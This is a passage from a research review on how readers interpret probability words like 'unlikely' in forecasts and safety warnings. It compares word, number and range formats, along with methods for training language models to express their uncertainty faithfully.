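Players evacuated more often at every probability level when the forecast used the positive phrase. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions with positive phrases and 11% with negative ones, but they evacuated needlessly in 31% of decisions with positive phrases and 17% with negative ones. They made more wrong decisions overall with positive phrases (37% against 28%) but still earned more points, because the penalty for failing to evacuate before a landslide was ten times the penalty for a needless evacuation.

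The advantage of the positive phrases depends on those penalties. In every 100 decisions, the positive phrases led to about five fewer missed landslides and about 14 more needless evacuations. Avoiding a missed landslide was worth 70 points, because players won 20 instead of losing 50, so they gained about 350 points and lost about 70 (14 × 5). If the penalty for a needless evacuation had been more than 25 points instead of 5, players would have scored higher with the negative phrases, assuming they made the same choices. Real evacuations can be very expensive, so the game doesn't show that positive phrases generally lead to better decisions.

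Feedback didn't remove the effect. The effect shrank in the middle rounds but grew again towards the end, after players had seen dozens of outcomes.

Every player saw both kinds of phrase, which may have made the difference in wording more noticeable than it would be in real life. Someone who reads "unlikely" in one forecast and "a small probability" in the next may assume that the forecaster means something different. The phrases may also have differed in meaning, but only at the highest probability level, where the British students who put numbers on them gave the positive phrase a higher number.

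### When the unlikely harm happens

If a chatbot correctly told a million people that a harm with a 20% risk was "unlikely", about 200,000 of them would still be harmed, and many of those might conclude that the chatbot had been wrong.

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested how a forecaster's reputation changes when an unlikely outcome happens. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would extend 3.5 km from an eruption. Some read that this was "unlikely" and others that it had a "20% likelihood". They rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far. The volcanologist lost credibility either way, but lost more after saying "unlikely". People also judged the "unlikely" forecast to be less correct than the numerical one, although both were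 consistent with what happened.

The result was similar for floods and forest fires in a second experiment with 243 people. A range of "10–30% likelihood" protected the forecaster about as well as "20% likelihood", so the advantage of numbers doesn't seem to depend on giving a single figure.

The loss of credibility didn't lead to different choices depending on whether the earlier forecast had used a word or a number. In the volcano experiment, participants had to decide whether to evacuate a city when the same expert repeated the forecast two years later. In the flood and fire experiment, they said how much they would pay for home insurance. Their answers changed after the unlikely event happened, but by about the same amount for both kinds of forecast. Many people in the volcano experiment said it was better to be safe than sorry, and they lost nothing by being cautious.

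Jenkins and colleagues recommended using numbers to describe "unlikely" events wherever possible. But the less probable outcome followed every forecast in their experiments, so they couldn't show what happens to a forecaster's reputation when an "unlikely" event doesn't occur.

Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, tested both outcomes. A financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of it (25% in the second experiment). If the stock rose, people found the adviser more credible after a numerical forecast, as Jenkins and colleagues would have expected. If the stock fell, they found the adviser more credible when the forecast had been "unlikely". The choice between words and numbers made no reliable difference when the forecast was "likely" or about 70–75%.

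This pattern suggests that people don't simply prefer numbers. "Unlikely" clearly suggests that the event won't happen, so the forecaster looks more wrong if it happens and more right if it doesn't. A "20% chance" is more ambiguous, so the outcome has less effect on how right or wrong the forecaster looks.

A forecaster who cares only about reputation might therefore do better over many forecasts by saying "unlikely" than by giving a number, since most unlikely events don't happen. In the first investment experiment, the word lowered the adviser's credibility by 0.96 standard deviations compared with the number when the stock rose, and raised it by 0.80 when the stock fell. If these effects averaged out over repeated forecasts, "unlikely" would help the adviser's reputation for any event with less than about a 45% chance. In the second experiment, the loss was 0.80 and the gain was 0.46,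 which lowers that limit to about 37%.

The calculation probably makes "unlikely" look better for safety warnings than it is. The participants had to rate the adviser whatever happened, but someone who takes a medicine will probably remember the warning if they have a reaction and may never think about it again if they don't.

In the second investment experiment, the 141 people asked to put a number on "unlikely" gave a surprisingly high average of 48%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. This may be partly because participants had just rated how clearly the adviser communicated the probability that the outcome would not occur, so some may have given the probability of the stock not rising. A user who misread a safety warning in a similar way would greatly overestimate the risk.

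Replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance" may not protect a forecaster's credibility when the harm happens. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, a conference poster, Jenkins and Harris (2018) tested a similar pair, "doubtful" and "a small chance", on floods that occurred despite the forecast. People judged the expert who had said "doubtful" to be less correct, but the expert's credibility fell by about the same amount with either phrase. The wording affected credibility only for high probabilities, where the phrases were "not entirely definite" and "a good chance". Jenkins and Harris suggest that "a small chance" may have had little advantage because its direction is ambiguous. Their full paper (2020) added forecasts that were followed by the more probable outcome, and again found that communicators seemed less credible and less correct when the outcome went against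 the direction of their words.

The landslide players had more trust in forecasters who used positive phrases, but this is also weak evidence because they were judging an imagined disaster. It is therefore uncertain whether replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance" would improve a chatbot's reputation much.

### False reassurance and needless alarm

Words can make people less worried than numbers do. In a 2014 study of forecasts for a volcanic eruption, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found that fewer people chose to evacuate a town when the forecast used words than when it used equivalent numbers. Participants also found the words more ambiguous. The difference was larger among scientists, perhaps because they were more used to numerical probabilities.

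This is the reverse of what happened with drug leaflets, but the eruption forecasts involved much higher probabilities, including ranges of 45–55% and 73–83%. People tend to read verbal probabilities as closer to the middle of the scale than the writer intended. That would make a 1-in-1,000 side effect seem more likely than it is, and an 80% chance of an eruption seem less likely. Doyle and colleagues could also be right that people saw words as less certain.

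Many participants in that study also misunderstood how a probability depends on the period it covers. Users could misread a warning that an action is "unlikely to cause harm" in the same way. If a command has a 1% chance of deleting files each time someone runs it, harm is unlikely on any one run, but the chance of at least one loss in 50 independent runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A user who runs the command every week may be reassured about this cumulative risk by a warning that covers only a single run.

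More alarming wording can also cause harm. In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. According to Büchter and colleagues, the absolute increase was 0.014%, or about one extra case in 7,000 women. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The scare came from a relative risk figure rather than a probability word, but it shows that avoiding one risk can expose people to others.

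The wording that replaces "unlikely" also matters. A series of decision experiments with 3,207 participants tested phrases from real risk communications that conveyed only that a harm was possible. These phrases made the risk seem substantially higher than the other wordings and numbers did. From "a small chance of harm", readers at least learn that the chance is small. A developer who had a model replace "unlikely to cause harm" with "this could cause harm" would probably alarm people more, and would give them less information about the size of the risk.

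A positive phrase makes most sense when the harm is serious and the precaution is easy, such as backing up files before running a command. It is riskier when the precaution is itself dangerous, such as stopping a necessary medicine. But the writer of a warning often doesn't know how burdensome a precaution will be for each reader. In the opening example, the true risk was 25%, so someone whose backup costs 20 should make one and someone whose backup costs 27 should not. A phrase that leads both to back up leaves the second person 2 units worse off on average, and a phrase that leads both to skip the backup leaves the first person 5 units worse off. Each needs to know the risk accurately enough to compare it with their own break-even point, and "unlikely" and "a small chance" are too vague for that.

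## Which wording or format reduces misreading?

Of the remedies tested on readers, putting a number beside "unlikely" or in place of it reduces misreading the most. It brings readers' interpretations closer to one another and to what the writer meant. Changing "unlikely" to "a small chance" mainly alters what the sentence implies. Prompting or training a model changes which words it chooses, but not how people read them.

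### Numbers beside the word

Wintle and colleagues divided 924 readers of intelligence statements into four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could click a link to the official US table of ranges, and the third could hover over a word to see its range in a tooltip. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "unlikely (20–45%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
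|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the tooltip did little to reduce misreading, largely because people often didn't use them. Only 47% of the second group opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. In the third group, 46% reported using the tooltip, for four or five statements each, even though the researchers had added instructions pointing it out after only 4 of 12 people noticed it in a pilot. Among people who used these aids at least once, overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip. An AI company that publishes a table of what its model means by "unlikely" should expect most users to ignore it.

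The overlap score divides the part that two ranges share by the total span they cover. If the ranges don't meet, the gap between them counts as negative overlap. For example, if someone misreads "very unlikely" (officially 5–20%) as "very likely" and answers 60–80%, the gap is 40 points and the total span is 75, so the score is −53%. A few such reversals can therefore lower the average score a lot.

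The measure also penalises precise readers. Mandel and Irwin point out that someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% scores only 50% against an official range of 40–60%, although the whole answer lies inside it. They prefer to calculate the share of the reader's range that falls within the official one. When they rescored the data from Wintle and colleagues this way, agreement was higher in every format and the brackets kept their advantage.

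Some of that advantage may come from copying, since a reader who repeats the bracketed range scores 100%. Even so, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. The brackets narrowed the spread most for "very unlikely" and "very likely". Readers who saw the brackets still read "unlikely" as somewhat less probable than the official range suggests. The range may be the problem, since it runs up to 45%.

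Bracketed numbers also helped readers interpret IPCC sentences. In a 2012 study by Budescu's team, 30% of readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges when the sentences included brackets, compared with 19% when readers had access to the IPCC's table and 21% when they had neither. In the team's later study, in 24 countries and 17 languages, average overlap was 33.6% with brackets and 18.5% with a link to the table. Harris and colleagues found that readings of "unlikely" stayed further from 50% when the range gave both ends ("0–33%") than when it gave only one ("< 33%").

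### Does the word add anything to the number?

Mandel and Irwin compared words, numbers and both in an experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's table of phrases, then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the group, the forecast called an outcome "unlikely", gave it "a 10%–40% chance", or did both. Other participants read the equivalent forecasts for "likely" and 60–90%. These are the results for the 902 people whose copy of the table included the numerical ranges:

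| Forecast | Average overlap with NATO's range | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answered 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Words and range | 72% | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% | 6% |

Adding the word to the number did not reliably change agreement. People who saw only the words barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely", and the median answer for each was close to 50%. About 11% of this group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate such words into numbers at all, and they found no sign that these people were worse at arithmetic.

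The forecast may have encouraged some of these answers, because it said that "half of these civilians" would survive or die, and a hurried participant could have repeated the half as 50%. That would help explain why readings of "unlikely" were so much higher than in other studies. It can't explain the whole result, because the words-only group still agreed less with NATO's ranges after the researchers removed everyone who had answered 49–51%. People given only words did better when they looked at NATO's table again just before answering, but still worse than people who had the number in the sentence.

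Describing the risk of a side effect with a word as well as a number can increase misreading. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues in which some people read that a side effect of a cancer treatment was "common" and affected "up to 1 in 10", while others saw only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who also saw the word overestimated it by far more and gave more varied answers. This is probably because people take "common" to mean about 59%, far above 1 in 10, whereas "unlikely" roughly fits 10–40%. If so, a word beside a number distorts readers' estimates mainly when the two don't match.

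These experiments measured what probability readers had in mind, but not what else they inferred from the sentence. In the climate experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, people expected 62 scientists in 100 to agree with a forecast of "a 10–33% probability", but only 42 to agree with "unlikely". Using a number alone can therefore reduce the suggestion of dissent. The researchers did not test "unlikely (10–33%)", so the negative word might still suggest some dissent with the number beside it.

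### Word lists built from readers' interpretations

With an official table of probability terms, readers have to learn what the writer means by each term. Writers can instead fit the table to what readers already take the terms to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such tables in two ways in their 2015 paper *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

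In the simpler method, people give the single number that best matches each phrase. The researchers plot the answers for two neighbouring phrases, such as "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and put the boundary where the curves cross. People gave numbers below that point more often for "very unlikely" and numbers above it more often for "unlikely".

The other method also uses the lowest and highest numbers that each person would accept. From these, the researchers draw a curve, which psychologists call a membership function, for each person. It shows how well every probability fits the phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The researchers then average the curves. If 20% had an average score of 0.5 for "unlikely" and 0.3 for "very unlikely", they would assign it to "unlikely".

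Ho and colleagues applied both methods to the answers of about 340 Americans:

| Phrase | IPCC | From best numbers | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

They then compared the lists with how British and Australian participants had read IPCC sentences. The IPCC's ranges contained 27% of the British best estimates and 25% of the Australian ones, although these readers could consult the IPCC's table. The list from membership functions contained 50% and 45%, and the other new list 44% and 41%. In a second study, the researchers built lists from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. The membership-function list matched 79% of the British analysts' readings,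 the list based on single best numbers 58%, an official British list 56%, and an official US list 53%.

A list like this corrects the average error by changing the ranges assigned to the terms. It doesn't change how people read "unlikely", so it can't make them agree. About half or more of the climate readings fell outside even the new ranges. The analysts' best-fitting numbers for "unlikely" averaged 31% in Canada and 28% in Britain, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points in both groups.

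The climate lists would also be awkward in a safety warning. Their four phrases cover the whole scale, so a 42% risk counts as "likely" in the membership-function list. A developer would need a phrase for the middle of the scale and ratings from the product's own users. Ho and colleagues recommend a separate list for each subject, because people may read "unlikely" differently for a simple painkiller than for an experimental treatment.

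### "A small chance of harm" and "likely to be safe"

Replacing "unlikely to cause harm" with the positive phrase "a small chance of harm" mostly changes the implication. In the flood experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, positive phrases drew more attention to the event, while readers' average estimates stayed similar and agreed somewhat more closely. Readers still can't tell from the new wording whether the risk is 5% or 25%. The change can also affect decisions. In the landslide game, positive phrases led to fewer missed landslides but more needless evacuations.

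"Likely to be safe" removes the negative word but still draws attention to harm not happening. Juanchich and colleagues found that such rewording made a forecast sound less disputed in only one of two experiments. It also may not convey a lower risk. People in both Wintle's experiment and Kucharski's quiz took "likely" to mean 73% on average. Users who subtract that from 100 will infer a 27% risk of harm, while the same two groups put "unlikely" at 29% and 19%. Naming the outcome, as in "likely to leave your files intact", at least avoids implying safety from every other danger.

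### Prompting a model to hedge faithfully

Other remedies change the model. Two methods from 2025 try to make a model sound as sure of an answer as it really is. Both estimate the model's confidence from repeated answers to the same question, as Liu and Cohan did. A second model then rates how decisive the original answer sounds, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score for a single claim is

1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

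If a model names a film's director without hedging but gives that name in only 60% of repeated answers, it scores 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6. The published scores average over ten levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adds standing instructions to the model's prompt. The most successful version tells the model that it has good insight into its own certainty, and gives sample hedges with the probabilities they convey. On questions about little-known people and films, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 when simply asked to hedge if unsure, and 0.75 with these instructions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model went from 0.53 to about 0.73. Both models scored 0.68 to 0.69 when the instructions included the sample hedges but didn't mention self-insight, so the examples account for well over half of the gain.

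Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. That is a good sign for usability, but it doesn't show what probability the raters understood the wording to mean.

There are no separate results for low-likelihood phrases, and the method could score them wrongly. In one example given to the rating model, there is "little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed a film. The sentence expresses strong confidence that the novelist directed it, but its decisiveness score in the example is only 0.129. Similarly, a model could get a low decisiveness score for writing that there is little chance of a harm, even if it was highly confident that the harm was improbable.

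### Training a model on its own uncertainty

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which changes the model itself. The researchers collect ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 questions and estimate its confidence in each answer by comparing that answer with the other nine. A fixed table converts the confidence into a hedge, and another model rewrites the answer to include it. The researchers then train the original model on the rewritten answers.

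One model, OLMo2 13B, rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with only 0.58 when it was asked to hedge. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. A version that predicted a number instead of choosing a phrase did slightly better on all three sets, scoring 0.78 to 0.81. Eikema and colleagues suggest this may be because no second model was needed to interpret the number.

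This method's table assigns "impossible" to confidence up to 10%, "almost impossible" to 10–20% and "unlikely" to 20–30%. The trained model called 54% of its answers impossible or almost impossible, and gave sentences such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us" as its best answer to a question. Answers labelled "impossible" or "almost impossible" made up only 38% of those with poor faithfulness scores, so the model seems to have used these two labels comparatively well. In another version, which added the hedge as a separate sentence, they made up 48% of all answers and 72% of those with poor scores. "Unlikely" appeared in only about 30 to 40 of the 932 answers in each version, which is too few to judge.

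Good scores on this test wouldn't justify using the same table for harms, because it would label an 8% risk "impossible". The table is based on average human readings, and some people do take "impossible" to mean a chance above zero, but a patient who reads that a reaction is impossible has no reason to watch for it.

Both methods also base how certain a model sounds on how consistent its answers are, not on how likely the harm is or whether the answer is correct. If a model answers "the risk is 20%" every time, these methods would have it sound certain, even if 20% is wrong.

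Asking for an explanation made most models' readings of a given word more consistent but didn't bring their averages into line with people's. Giving models exact summary figures doesn't help much either, since Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that they still chose poorly matched words. If choosing the word is the weak step, a developer can have the system print the figure instead, or have ordinary software pick the word from a fixed list.

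### Does a precise number mislead more than a vague word?

The main objection to printing the figure is that the model's estimate may be wrong, and "a 5% chance" sounds like a measurement where "unlikely" sounds like a judgment. Ho and colleagues give this fear of false precision as one reason people avoid exact numbers.

When a model underestimates a risk, the word "unlikely" can protect more people than a number. Suppose a precaution is worth taking above a 10% risk, and a model estimates 5% when the true risk is 20%. If it writes "5%", everyone who believes it will skip the precaution. If it writes "unlikely", and readers' interpretations follow a beta distribution with the average and spread that Wintle and colleagues found, about 79% of users will put the risk above 10% and take the precaution.

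But the same 79% would take the precaution if the model were right and the risk was 5%. The vague word makes most readers overestimate any risk that small, which helps when the model's estimate is too low but wastes effort when it is accurate. A developer who wants more caution can get it more reliably by correcting the estimate or recommending the precaution outright.

Numbers also make bad estimates easier to find. If a model estimates a 5% chance of damage for each of a thousand commands and 200 of them cause damage, the error is obvious, whereas "unlikely" could count as correct under all three official tables. Mandel and Irwin mention an old suggestion that forecasters like words partly because they are harder to check.

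Experience suggests that human experts can get over their reluctance to use numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members at first worried that readers would mistake the numbers for scientific calculations. They got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial reported that the unit paid more attention to its judgments.

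The usual reply to the charge of false precision is to give a range. Mandel and Irwin favour ranges without probability words, because a range in brackets after a word is ambiguous. In "unlikely (20–45%)", the range defines the word, so the analyst may firmly believe that the chance is 25%, but a reader could easily think that the analyst can't narrow it down any further. Without the word, the range can show how uncertain this particular estimate is. Ho and colleagues would keep the word but narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "very likely" with 90–95% instead of the full range that defines the term.

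Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people drew different conclusions from the same probability range, often ones that suited their existing views. Adding a best estimate reduced the variation. A model that wrongly gives a probability of 5% may also give an equally wrong range of 3–8%. The models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was, which gives little reason to trust the width of their ranges.

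A model's numbers may not match its words. Liu and colleagues compared how decisive GPT-4o-Mini's answers sounded with the percentage confidence it gave when asked. The match scored 0.36, below the 0.5 expected if the two were unrelated. If the same happens with risks, a model's warning could combine a word with a number that doesn't match it.

None of these experiments compared the decisions of people given a number from a model known to be badly calibrated with those of people given a vague word. The objection is weakest when the figure comes from outside the model, such as the rate of a side effect in a clinical trial, and strongest when the model has no data on the case and would have to make the figure up. In the latter situation, "I have no reliable estimate of the risk" is more accurate than "5%" or "unlikely".

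The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ask models to express uncertainty in ordinary conversational language by default and to give numbers on request. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Neither document defines "unlikely" or specifies when a warning should include a figure. OpenAI's default is understandable for doubts about an answer, but words alone did worst at conveying the size of a risk in both experiments on format.

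### One warning, rewritten four ways

Suppose a coding assistant tells a user, "This command is unlikely to delete any of your files." Its best estimate of the chance of deletion is 15%, based on records of similar commands, but those records are so limited that the true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

| New wording | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a small chance that this command will delete some of your files." | Draws attention to the loss, so more people will probably make a backup. People's average reading of similar phrases is 15–19%. | More needless backups. Readers still have to guess the number. |
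| "This command is likely to leave all your files intact." | Avoids the negative word, and names the good outcome more exactly than "safe" would. | Draws attention away from the loss. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 73% will infer a 27% risk. |
| "This command is unlikely to delete any of your files (about a 15% chance)." | Should reduce both disagreement and average error, because the number is in the sentence and fits the word. | "Unlikely" may still discourage a backup, and the figure hides how thin the records are. |
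| "There is about a 15% chance that this command will delete some of your files, based on limited records. The true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 30%." | Gives the size of the risk and shows how uncertain the estimate is, without the negative word. | Takes longer to read. People may interpret the range differently, and the range may itself be wrong. |

The first two warnings influence every user the same way, while the last two let each user decide whether the risk justifies the effort of making a backup.
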